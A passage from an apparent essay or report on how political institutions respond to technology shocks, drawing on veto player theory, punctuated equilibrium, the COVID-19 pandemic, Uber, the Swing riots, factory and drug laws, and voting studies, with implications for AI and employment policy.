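If the governing party could act alone, it would move the rule to 50. If the upper house must also agree, the strictest rule that can pass is 30. If the president also has a veto, the present rule is the only one that all three accept.

The coalition partner makes no difference once the upper house has a veto. Its preferred policy lies between those of the governing party and the upper house, so it accepts every change that both accept. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed", so counting veto players can be misleading. In France, for example, the president can refuse to sign government ordinances, but this matters little when the president and the parliamentary majority are from the same political side. When President Mitterrand, a Socialist, refused to sign the ordinances of a right-wing majority, the majority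 had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

The last column of the table shows a technology shock in which AI advances until the rule at 20 has only the effect that a rule at 5 used to have. All four players now want a stricter rule, and they can agree on anything up to 15. The shock ends the deadlock, but even the strictest rule they can agree on is weaker than the old rule was before the shock. A country with many vetoes may therefore respond to a shock and still end up with less protection than it had before.

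Most real policies have more than one dimension, and a legislature with hundreds of members can form different majorities on different days, so small changes are possible even where the simple example rules them out. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, uses this to explain why President Clinton's ambitious health plan failed while smaller changes later passed. He also describes what happened when the European Community reduced its vetoes. Until 1987 each member government could in practice block a law. The Single European Act then let a large majority of governments decide many questions, and they passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years.

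Tsebelis does not think easier policy change is better in itself, since people who like the present policy have reason to want obstacles to changing it. But he warns that if a political system cannot change policy, pressure for change may bring down the government or the whole regime, or judges and officials may begin to make policy themselves.

### Counting reforms in Western Europe

*Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (Tsebelis 1999) was an early test of veto player theory, using laws on working time and conditions in fifteen Western European countries from 1981 to 1991. As the theory predicts, governments passed fewer significant laws when their parties were further apart ideologically. But the test covered only 75 laws, and later studies had mixed results.

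*Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) covers about 5,600 reforms of social, labour, economic and tax policy in 13 countries over roughly twenty years from the mid-1980s. Most were collected from the country reports of the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm. Each concrete measure was counted separately, giving an average of about 18 per country a year.

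Across all governments, the distance between the coalition parties had no clear effect on the number of reforms. It mattered only in coalitions that would lose their majority if any one party left. In these, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year when the parties were most alike to about 14 when they were furthest apart. Angelova and colleagues had expected this because a larger coalition can often do without one of its members, and a minority government needs votes from opposition parties, which the measure leaves out. So the theory seems to work where researchers can tell who holds a veto, but that is often hard to know in advance.

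Recessions and changes of government had clearer effects. Governments introduced about 26 per cent more reforms in years when the economy shrank. They also introduced more when they were further on the left–right scale from the governments of the previous four years, with about 18 measures a year at the smallest distance and 25 at the largest. This fits the idea that electoral turnover can allow reforms that had been blocked, provided that the new government wants something different.

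The same figures are evidence against holding elections more often. Governments introduced about a fifth fewer reforms in election years, and about 9 per cent more for each additional year left in the term. But Angelova and colleagues counted reforms without assessing their results.

### Stability without rigidity

In *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010) found that countries with more veto players, who can block policy changes, did not adapt less. They dispute the view, common among economists, that more vetoes make a country's promises more credible but its policies less adaptable. Credibility matters because investors, developers and workers all need to know that a rule will last. They call a policy adaptable if it responds properly to economic shocks, and stable if it does not change for other reasons. They compared indexes of both across countries,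 controlling for income, region and legal tradition, and found no sign that countries with more of one had less of the other. In their account, Chile kept its promises better than Argentina and also adjusted better when policies failed.

Their explanation starts from politicians' expectation that they will lose power. In a simple example, three parties are assigned seats at the negotiating table at random each term. If there is one seat, the party that holds it has only a one-in-three chance of having a say next term, so it has good reason to write its policy into a constitution or treaty so that its rivals cannot undo it. If there are two seats, the chance rises to two in three, and the party has less need to constrain future policy. It also has more to gain from cooperating, since it will probably deal with the same people again.

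Tommasi and colleagues call their cross-country evidence preliminary, and ratings of "adaptability" may partly reflect how well a country's economy was doing. Their argument still matters for AI because a government that fears losing the next election might write a technical threshold into law to protect it from a successor, which would also stop the successor from correcting it. Making the threshold adaptable would then require some agreement between the parties, and removing a veto might make that agreement harder to reach.

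### Long stillness and sudden jumps

Veto-player theory explains whether policy can change at a given moment. The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones focused instead on how policy changes over decades. Their theory of punctuated equilibrium, named after a theory of evolution, holds that policy stays nearly still for long periods and then changes abruptly. *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* (True, Jones and Baumgartner, 2006) aims to explain both the stability and the abrupt changes together.

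The theory relies on two kinds of friction. Institutions make agreement difficult, and politicians can attend to only a few subjects at a time. Governments therefore do little about a growing problem until it becomes serious enough to get politicians' attention and overcome opposition. They then correct years of neglect at once, and may go too far.

A simple calculation shows how faster change would affect this pattern. Suppose a problem grows by one unit a year, a legislature begins work when the gap reaches ten units, and the work takes two years. The legislature will then have to close a gap of 12 units at once. If the problem grows by four units a year, the legislature begins work after only two and a half years, but the gap reaches 18 units before the law passes. Faster technology would bring sudden changes closer together and make each one bigger, unless the legislature also worked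 faster.

Researchers have mostly tested the theory on public budgets, because money is easy to compare across subjects and countries. Baumgartner (2012) plotted annual changes in about sixty categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2008. The great majority lay between a 5 per cent cut and a 15 per cent increase. But extreme changes, including increases of over 150 per cent, were much more common than in a bell curve, a pattern statisticians call "fat tails".

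Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, found fat tails in the distribution of budget changes in many Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary. They concluded that these changes follow a power law. Under a power law with an exponent of 3, for example, a change ten times as large is a thousand times rarer, whereas under a bell curve a change ten times the typical size almost never happens. In most countries, increases were more abrupt than cuts, and local governments changed their budgets more smoothly than national ones. The size of the tails varied with a country's formal institutions, as we would expect if those institutions cause friction.

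Critics have questioned both whether changes in public spending follow a power law and what it would mean if they did. Fatke (2019), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, reanalysed American spending data. Earlier researchers had inferred a power law from a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes, but other distributions can look almost as straight. Fatke could not rule out a power law, but found that three other distributions fitted about equally well. The data on overall spending contained 204 changes, of which only 60 lay in the tail, too few to determine which distribution was correct.

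*Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking* (2019) raises a more serious objection, that fat tails are evidence of friction only if the problems reaching a government themselves follow a bell curve. Suppose a government with no friction responds exactly in proportion to events, and events are ten times as variable in one year out of ten as in the other nine. Policy changes of more than three standard deviations would then occur in about 3.2 per cent of cases, about twelve times as often as under a bell curve, entirely because of the uneven events. Advances in AI also arrive unevenly, so a sudden burst of AI laws would not prove that institutions had been holding policy back.

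Baumgartner, Mortensen and colleagues (2009) partly meet this objection by comparing successive stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. Within each country, every stage deals with the same stream of problems, yet change became more abrupt at later stages, where agreement is harder to reach. This pattern is better evidence of friction than the overall shape of a budget, but it does not show how much faster a country would adapt if it removed a stage.

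Shafi and Mallinson's *Evaluating Punctuated Equilibrium Dynamics within a Crisis Context* reports that researchers have found more large policy shifts in the few autocracies they have studied than in democracies. The theory might seem to predict the opposite, because autocracies have fewer formal vetoes. The likely reason for the large shifts is that censorship and fear keep bad news from rulers until a problem is severe. Removing vetoes helps a government decide faster, but it may take longer to notice problems if its critics are removed too.

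Fernandez-i-Marin, Hurka and colleagues (2022) found in *Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change* that economic crises made changes in social, environmental and moral policy more gradual. Angelova and colleagues found more reforms in recessions, but both can be true if governments pass many small measures, or if an emergency in one field draws attention from others. A recession caused by AI might therefore leave legislators with less time for AI safety.

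### The pandemic as a test of speed

The COVID-19 pandemic is the closest the world's governments have come to being tested simultaneously. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020 and a pandemic on 11 March. Within a few weeks, governments of every kind were using much the same information to decide whether to close schools, workplaces and borders.

Most of the evidence suggests that democracies responded more slowly to COVID-19. Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, found that among the rich countries of the OECD, the more democratic ones took longer to react. Redlin (2022), in *Differences in NPI strategies against COVID-19*, used daily data for 173 countries up to October 2021 and found that democracies and countries with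 stronger institutions were slower to impose lockdowns and chose milder ones. Richer countries also had milder lockdowns but imposed them sooner, so wealth and democracy, which often go together, had opposite relationships with speed.

Not all studies agree with this result. *COVID-19 and democracy* (Sorsa and Kivikoski, 2023), a review of 94 articles from the first two years of the pandemic, includes a study of 152 countries that found no link between democracy and speed of response. Response times are also hard to compare because the virus reached countries on different dates, and some had much more warning than others.

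Governments copied each other a great deal. Sebhatu and colleagues found that governments based their decisions on what other countries did, and that democracies were the most sensitive to this. Copying is a sensible way to decide faster when there is no time for a trial, even though governments that copy this fast cannot wait for each other's results.

Governments can make similar decisions without copying each other. *The value conflict between freedom and security* points out that many national pandemic plans already provided for closing schools, so governments that closed them in the same week may have been following their own plans. Border closures are better evidence of copying, though not of learning, because some plans left them out.

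Faster action against COVID-19 should have saved lives, because infections that double every three days grow about fivefold in a week. *Timing of non-pharmaceutical interventions to mitigate COVID-19 transmission* concludes that measures to slow the spread are worth most when governments take them early. Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman (2020) estimated with an epidemic model that taking the same American measures one week earlier would have prevented tens of thousands of deaths by early May 2020. But their simulation assumes that the measures caused the slowdown in infections.

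Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha (2020) found that in every country and American state they studied, the growth rate of daily Covid-19 deaths fell close to zero within 20 to 30 days of the 25th death, even though policies differed widely. They argued that researchers who ignored this pattern might overstate the effect of government orders. People who read about overflowing hospitals may stay at home without an order.

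But the difference between 20 and 30 days can greatly affect the number of deaths. Suppose daily deaths double every three days at first, and their growth then slows steadily until it stops. Daily deaths end up about 10 times as high as they began if this takes 20 days, and 32 times as high if it takes 30. Places whose growth rates soon looked alike could therefore have had very different numbers of deaths, and an early order could have prevented many deaths even if voluntary caution would eventually have stopped the growth.

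Responses varied in quality as well as speed. *Estimating and explaining cross-country variation in the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Banholzer, Feuerriegel and Vach, 2022) compared 40 countries in the first wave of COVID-19. The same kinds of measures reduced transmission more in Switzerland, New Zealand and Iceland than in Singapore, South Africa and France. Early action probably helped, but the date of a country's first lockdown is a poor guide to how well it coped.

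A slower start did not necessarily make democracies worse at handling the disease. *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* reports an analysis by The Economist of epidemics from 1960 to early 2020, in which democracies had lower death rates on average. One possible reason is that news travels more freely in democracies. In Wuhan, the police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang in January 2020 for warning colleagues about the new illness. China later imposed strict controls very quickly, but it kept them long after most countries had changed course and dropped them abruptly in December 2022, after public protests.

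Rapid emergency action also did political harm. Sorsa and Kivikoski concluded that the pandemic narrowed democracy in most parts of the world, though usually only temporarily, and that established democracies were resilient.

The pandemic shows that democracies can act within weeks, but it was in some respects easier to respond to than AI would be. Governments had daily counts of deaths, public health laws and a century of experience with epidemics. They would have comparable advantages in an AI emergency only if the harm were visible and an agency already had the power to act. They would have no daily count of the harm from a slow loss of jobs, or from a system that behaves well until it is widely used.

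### Uber in three countries

Digital companies have tested governments more slowly, by bringing the same product to countries with different institutions. *Regulating Uber* (2018), by the political scientist Kathleen Thelen, compares Uber's arrival in the United States, Germany and Sweden. The company offered much the same service in all three, but the outcomes differed, mainly because it provoked a different argument in each country.

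In American cities, Uber presented itself as the consumer's ally against a protected taxi trade. It launched without waiting for permission, built a large following and then asked its passengers to lobby their politicians. Most states eventually passed laws legalizing its business.

In Germany, the argument was about fair competition. Taxi firms had to hold licences, charge fixed fares and accept passengers even when the trip was unprofitable, and they objected to a rival that did none of this. Their strong national associations took Uber to court, and in 2015 a Frankfurt court banned UberPop, the service that used unlicensed drivers, nationwide.

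Sweden had deregulated its taxis in 1990, so the dispute over Uber there was about tax rather than access to the market. Unions, employers and the state all had an interest in making drivers pay the same taxes as everyone else, and the government looked for ways to bring them into the tax system. Uber withdrew UberPop in 2016 but kept operating with licensed drivers.

These cases are hard to rank by speed. Germany responded quickly because its courts could apply an existing law, whereas American legislators wrote many new laws, largely to accommodate what had already happened. Whether the German response was better depends on how one weighs cheap rides against drivers' working conditions. Thelen's comparison of three countries cannot separate the effect of each institution, but it suggests that a country's response depends heavily on which groups are already organised when a technology arrives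 and which laws they can use.

The welfare state is the institution that matters most for automation. Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda's *Automation and the Welfare State* (2019) used surveys conducted in 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012. It found that people whose jobs consisted largely of routine tasks, which are the easiest to automate, were more likely to want the government to redistribute income. They seemed to see redistribution as a kind of insurance. The study measured what people wanted, which may differ from what governments offer.

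### AI and work in 33 parliaments

So far, politicians talking about AI and jobs have hardly mentioned compensation. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A search for terms related to AI and automation narrowed these to 19,411. They then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without giving it the speaker's party, to identify 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work. Its judgements of relevance matched a human coder's in 97.8 per cent of a sample of 538.

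Parliamentary attention to AI and work is rising from a very low level. Speeches that mentioned AI grew from 1.06 per cent of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in early 2026, and the share of these that dealt with work grew from 18.0 to 33.8 per cent. The share of all speeches that dealt with both AI and work therefore roughly tripled, from about 0.2 to 0.6 per cent.

Chueri and Törnberg sorted the responses that speakers proposed into four groups. A speech could count towards two of them.

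| Response | Share of mentions | What it includes | Most common topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Support for firms, infrastructure, public AI strategies | Growth and national investment |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Safeguards, worker voice, limits on surveillance, bans, robot taxes | Copyright and creative work |
| Training | 20.6% | Reskilling, lifelong learning, AI literacy | Reskilling employees |
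| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter working hours | Income support |

The small share for compensation is surprising, because job loss and insecure incomes made up 53 per cent of the threats speakers described. The two compensation topics together had only 125 mentions in more than three years. Even the speeches about regulation dealt more with copyright and the creative industries than with employers who use algorithms to manage staff. The pattern was much the same when the researchers left out Taiwan and Singapore, where members talked about AI and work the most.

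Parties disagreed most about what AI means for workers. Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat, while 80 to 86 per cent of those from liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally. The radical right was positive even though several studies have linked its support to workers exposed to automation. The radical left was the only group that mainly wanted to regulate AI, while greens were evenly split between regulating and enabling it.

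Parties in government were more likely than those in opposition to call AI an opportunity and to favour investment, even after the study controlled for party family, country and year. Opposition parties spoke more of threats and regulation. This is unsurprising, since governments are responsible for growth and have national AI strategies to defend. The study cannot show that taking office changes a party's position. If it does, voters who elect a critical opposition may get a less critical government, and electoral turnover would change AI policy less than the campaign suggested. The differences between party families were larger than those between government and opposition, so it should still matter which party wins.

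Parliamentary speeches show what politicians pay attention to and how they argue, but they are poor evidence of policy. A government may regulate AI through an agency that nobody in parliament mentions, and opposition members can demand a ban they have no prospect of getting. Bills have to get past coalition partners, courts and officials, and employers and unions do much of their bargaining outside the chamber. Chueri and Törnberg also covered only plenary debates, mainly in lower houses, in countries with usable records. Most of the job losses that speakers feared had yet to happen, and the balance of debate could change quickly if they did.

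Speeches about compensation may also be rare for different reasons in different countries. A member of the Danish parliament has less reason to call for unemployment benefits than a legislator in a country where few workers have them. Where a welfare state already insures most workers, it will pay people who lose their jobs to AI without any new law. Legislators have almost nothing to decide in that case, so a count of speeches would miss the response.

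## Past technology shocks: job loss, unrest and reform

In 1830, an English farm labourer who lost work to a machine could claim poor relief from the parish. But the system was under strain, and landowners had enclosed much of the common land where labourers had kept a cow or a few sheep. That August, labourers began burning haystacks and breaking threshing machines. Less than two years later, Parliament passed the Great Reform Act, the first major change to the rules for electing the House of Commons in almost two centuries.

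Several things had to happen for a technology shock to cause unrest and for the unrest to cause reform. Labourers had to lose income they could not replace, and to riot instead of moving away. People in power had to feel threatened and decide that soldiers alone would not be enough. Somebody then had to put the new laws into effect. Researchers have tested these steps separately, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

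### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Threshing, the work of beating grain loose from its husks, provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much, and a water-powered one ten times as much. The Captain Swing riots, named after the mythical figure whose name appeared on the rioters' threatening letters, spread to 45 counties and involved more than 3,000 incidents. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army eventually restored order, and courts passed 252 death sentences, of which the government carried out 19.

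Labourers had other grievances too, including a poor harvest. To isolate the effect of the machines, Caprettini and Voth (2020) searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine (*Rage against the Machines*). They added the machines listed in official farming surveys and compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of the parishes with a machine and 13.6 per cent of those without.

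This gap could be misleading, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay, so parishes with the heaviest soil had about half as many machines as those with the lightest. The two kinds of parish were about equally prone to riots before 1830, but those with lighter soil had more afterwards, which is hard to explain unless the machines caused some of the riots.

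How many riots the machines caused is much less certain. In the simple comparison, each recorded machine is associated with about 0.4 extra riots, which would mean machines caused only 7 or 8 per cent of the total. That is probably too low, because the newspapers missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but a machine had been advertised in only 36 of them. The soil-based estimate is about 6.5 riots per recorded machine, but multiplying that by the number of recorded machines gives more riots than took place. The low end of its margin of error would still mean machines caused about three-fifths of the riots.

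Machines were less closely linked to riots where labourers had other ways to make a living. In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing town, the link was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. It was also weaker where less common land had been enclosed. Caprettini and Voth treat these comparisons as suggestive, since they could not use the soil method on the smaller groups. If they are right, predicting unrest requires knowing what other work is available nearby as well as how many jobs a machine destroys.

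The riots may also have slowed technological change. An earlier discussion paper with the same title, *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology were slower for decades in areas where riots had occurred. The published article does not repeat this finding in its abstract or conclusions, so the finding deserves less weight than the rest.

### From riots to the Reform Act

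In February 1830, six months before the first riot, the House of Commons voted against giving seats to Birmingham, Leeds and Manchester. At most 3 per cent of English people could vote, and some constituencies had almost no inhabitants. The Whigs, who favoured limited reform, took office that November under Earl Grey. Their reform bill survived a vote in March 1831 by 302 to 301, and Grey called an election to get a larger majority.

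The election was in effect a referendum on the bill, and it took place just after the riots. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They compared these counts with the share of seats that Whigs and their Radical allies won, allowing for how each constituency had voted before. Overall, that share rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831.

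| Method | Estimated effect on the reformers' share of seats | How much of the 13.7-point rise it would explain |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with controls | 0.47 points for each nearby riot | About a third |
| Matching similar constituencies | About 14 points where there was more than one nearby riot | About three-quarters |
| Using distance from the first riots | 2.5 points for each nearby riot | More than all of it |

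The figure in the first row is 0.47 multiplied by 9.5, the average number of nearby riots. Aidt and Franck themselves put the share at about half, apparently because they used the gap between the most and least affected constituencies. The last method relies on the fact that riots spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent. A constituency's walking distance from Sevenoaks could not depend on how it would vote in 1831, but it may reflect other things, such as closeness to London, which the researchers tried to account for.

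The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Nearby riots did not predict how constituencies voted in 1830, before most of the violence, or in 1835. Riots between 50 and 75 kilometres away had no clear effect either, so voters seem to have reacted to what they saw for themselves.

The MPs who had given the bill its one-vote majority in March seem to have had other motives. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize*, Aidt and Franck found that urban violence in an MP's area had some effect on the vote and rural violence had none. Petitions and peaceful public meetings mattered more. So did self-interest, since MPs were more likely to support the bill if their county stood to gain seats. Two more votes against would have blocked the bill, and they found that these influences were large enough to have changed that many votes.

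The House of Lords then rejected the bill. Grey resigned in May 1832, riots followed in the industrial towns, and the King promised to create enough new lords to pass it if necessary. The Lords gave way, and the bill became law in June.

Unrest probably sped up adaptation. Reformers had been bringing proposals to Parliament since the 1780s, with little success. Grey told the Lords that he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports a similar effect in Africa, where riots caused by droughts raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points.

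A government can respond quickly to a threat without doing much about the problem that caused it. The labourers who took the risks gained very little from the 1832 Reform Act, which gave votes to fairly prosperous householders and tenant farmers. Farm labourers had to wait until 1884 for the vote. In 1834 the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher.

Unrest does not reliably bring reform. Textile workers known as Luddites broke machines across the Midlands and the north of England from 1811 to 1816. Parliament made breaking stocking frames a capital crime in 1812, and the government sent thousands of troops. Violence was also serious in 1830, but by then a party that already wanted reform was about to take office, with a fairly clear idea of what it would propose.

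### Thirty-one years to appoint inspectors

Factory workers had no comparable moment of crisis. Parliament legislated for them early and repeatedly, and for three decades the laws hardly worked.

| Act | Main limits | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Apprentices: 12 hours a day, no night work | Local visitors, usually a magistrate and a clergyman |
| 1819 | Cotton mills: nobody under 9, and 12 hours a day for those under 16 | No effective means |
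| 1831 | Cotton mills: 12 hours a day for those under 18 | No procedure |
| 1833 | Cotton and woollen mills: nobody under 9, 8 hours a day for ages 9 to 13, 12 hours for ages 13 to 18 | Four salaried inspectors with power to impose penalties |

Sir Robert Peel, the mill owner who promoted the 1802 Act, employed young apprentices himself. According to UK Parliament's *Early factory legislation*, the visitors who were supposed to inspect mills were often acquaintances of the owners. According to Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, a House of Lords committee found in 1819 that magistrates in many counties had stopped appointing visitors, that the remaining visitors rarely reported, and that most owners no longer registered their mills, though Peel still did.

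The technology had also changed. Early mills needed fast rivers, often in remote valleys, so owners brought in orphans as apprentices. Steam engines let them build in towns and hire children who lived with their parents, and the 1802 Act did not cover those children. Parliament closed this gap only in 1819.

Even the inspectors of 1833 made a slow start. UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act* says there were about 4,000 mills and that owners widely evaded the law. Each inspector had about a thousand mills, and visiting two a day, six days a week, he would have needed about nineteen months to see them all once. The inspectors' assistants had no right to enter a mill until 1844.

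Most of this delay came in the implementing stage of the policy lag. Parliament had noticed the problem and decided to act by 1802, when the industry was still young, so a count of laws passed would make Britain look quick to respond. Innes points out that the early Acts did help later campaigners, who could argue that Parliament had already accepted responsibility for factory conditions and that only the extent and method of regulation were still in dispute. A weak AI law could help in the same way, provided that somebody keeps pressing for a stronger one.

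UK Parliament attributes the firmer mood of the 1830s largely to the struggle over political reform and to the campaign against slavery, since campaigners compared mill children with slaves. If that is correct, the farm labourers of 1830 may have indirectly helped mill children, though nobody has measured this effect.

### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

A disaster can give a stalled reform the support it lacks. In 1959 a company could sell a new drug in the United States if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days. That year Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* says he was mainly concerned with high prices and misleading advertisements. His bill made little progress, and EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment* says Congress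 seemed ready to block drug reform or accept only a mild version.

A German company began selling thalidomide as a sleeping pill in the late 1950s, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, warned that it was causing severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. In the United States Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve it because the safety data were inadequate.

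Kelsey's refusal kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but patients still got it from doctors. Tantibanchachai reports in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* that the company had already sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for what it called clinical trials. About 20,000 patients took the drug, at least 207 of them pregnant, and 17 later reported having babies with deformities. Kefauver alerted the press in July 1962 to revive the bill. Congress passed it unanimously on 2 October, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later.

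Congress could pass the law within three months of the scandal because Kefauver had spent three years preparing and FDA staff had drafted provisions to add. The law only partly addressed what had gone wrong with thalidomide. Its best-known rule required companies to prove that a drug works, but thalidomide did work as a sedative. More relevant provisions required patients in trials to give informed consent, companies to report their trials to the FDA, and every drug to have the agency's approval before going on sale.

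Tantibanchachai also notes that critics of the law have cited a fall in FDA approvals of new drugs, from an average of 46.2 a year before the amendments to 15.7 a year in the decade after. These figures do not show how many useful medicines patients lost, because some of the missing drugs would have been useless and approvals may have been falling for other reasons. But passing a law in three months leaves legislators little time to consider such losses.

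### Why some disasters change policy

Lori Bennear, an environmental economist at Duke University, uses the term "policy regret" for cases where the public shows little interest in reform before an extreme event and demands it afterwards (*Economic Analysis and Policy Regret*, 2014). *Policy Shock*, by Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. Some governments tightened standards or reorganised their agencies, while others made cosmetic changes that hid how little they had done.

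Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, an early presentation of the project, lists conditions that make a significant change more likely:

- The government had already put work into a reform that opponents had blocked.
- The harm was severe, with recognisable victims and villains.
- People thought it could happen to them. Similar technology or institutions can matter as much as geography.
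- Somebody told a persuasive story about what had gone wrong.
- Similar crises had happened before, giving officials a chance to refine their ideas.

Thalidomide met all of these conditions. The 1938 law that Kefauver wanted to strengthen had also followed a disaster, in which a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred Americans. Gradual job loss from AI would meet few of the conditions. It would have many victims but no single date, and employers, developers and foreign competitors could each blame the others. An AI accident that killed people would be a much stronger trigger for reform, but it might produce a law about accidents that does nothing for displaced workers.

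The list is more a set of hypotheses than a tested model. In *Recalibrating risk*, the concluding chapter of their 2017 book, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues say they deliberately chose cases in which regulation had usually changed. The book can therefore show how change happens but not how often. They name mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises that perhaps changed little. They also say the American Acid Rain Program of 1990 became law without a preceding crisis.

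Balleisen also says that the whole process often takes a decade or more, because investigators have to work out what happened and officials then have to write and apply complicated rules. The presentation's examples are the Dodd-Frank Act and the Basel III banking standards, both responses to the financial crisis of 2007–08. Congress passed Dodd-Frank in 2010, but regulators were still writing rules under it years later. The response to thalidomide is a misleading guide to how long a technically difficult AI law would take, unless someone has drafted most of it beforehand.

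### Imports, robots and votes

Most workers in rich democracies now have a vote, so a shock may affect election results even if nobody riots. The best-known modern study, *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020) by David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi, examined American areas that competed with Chinese imports. Imports are not a technology, but like threshing machines they took particular jobs from particular places within a few years. An area's exposure depended on which industries it had before imports surged. To exclude import changes caused by American demand, the study used China's sales to other rich countries.

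Between 2000 and 2016, exposed areas became more likely to elect a Republican to Congress and shifted towards the Republican candidate for president. Exposed counties with a white majority became more likely to elect a conservative Republican, while those where minorities were the majority became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. The researchers call their evidence "strong though not definitive".

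In a separate note on the 2016 presidential election, they estimated that Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have voted for Hillary Clinton if Chinese import penetration had grown half as much. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen (2018) reached the same conclusion about industrial robots in those states. Donald Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, so anything that moved one voter in a hundred could have decided the result. Neither estimate means that trade or robots moved a large share of the electorate.

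Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied robots and voting in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. If a survey records only people's present jobs, a man who lost his factory job to a robot and became a security guard looks unexposed to robots. The researchers therefore used people's characteristics and the job market before robots spread to predict what work each person would probably have done. They combined this with how easily robots could do that work and how fast the country was installing them. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers accounted for cultural attitudes and hostility to immigration.

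These effects are large enough to matter in a close election, but they do not explain most votes. In Colantone and Stanig's earlier study of imports in western Europe, radical-right parties averaged about 5 per cent of the vote, and their share was a little under two percentage points higher in areas where the import shock was one standard deviation larger.

Technology also creates contented voters. Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll (2022) followed British workers from 1997 to 2017 and found that those with moderate or high levels of education generally gained from the spread of computers at work. Those who gained became more likely to vote, and to support the Conservatives and whichever party was in government. AI may leave this group less contented, because it can do much of the office work that earlier computers made more valuable.

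All of these studies measure votes, which are far from regime breakdown. Voting for a new party is one way that citizens of a democracy are supposed to signal that a policy has failed, but it does not guarantee that the new government will respond effectively. The United States had a programme for workers who lost jobs to imports, but it reached very few of them. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated that each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker raised government transfers of all kinds by about $58 per head, of which only 23 cents came from this programme.

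### Weimar Germany and late Tsarist Russia

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) argues that the main danger from robots with general-purpose AI is that governments will notice and respond too slowly, and that job loss itself is secondary. It illustrates this with two cases that ended badly: late Tsarist Russia, which industrialised quickly under a regime with little representation, and Weimar Germany. German unemployment rose from just under 1.3 million in the summer of 1929 to more than 6 million by early 1932.

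Liu describes slow institutions as one of several contributing factors, alongside war, repression and existing political weakness in Russia, and fiscal limits and social conflict in Germany. Liu calls the cases "illustrative rather than predictive" and says they were chosen because they show the pattern clearly, so they cannot be used to estimate how often fast economic change ends in collapse.

The German case also calls for caution because the unemployment came mainly from a worldwide depression and a banking crisis, and only marginally from new machines. Unemployment also did not lead directly to dictatorship. Gary King and colleagues (2008) found that unemployed Germans turned more to the Communists, while the Nazis gained most among people such as shopkeepers and small farmers, who were poor but at little risk of unemployment. The Nazi share of the vote had fallen from 37 to 33 per cent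 by the time President Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor in January 1933. The United States remained a democracy even though about a quarter of its workers were unemployed that year.

Germany does support Liu's narrower point that the damage depends partly on what governments do for the people affected. From 1930 the chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, used emergency decrees to cut spending and raise taxes. Gregori Galofré-Vilà and colleagues (2021) compared about a thousand districts and found that the Nazis did better where these measures hit harder. The decrees were quick because they largely bypassed parliament, so the problem was poor judgement more than slowness.

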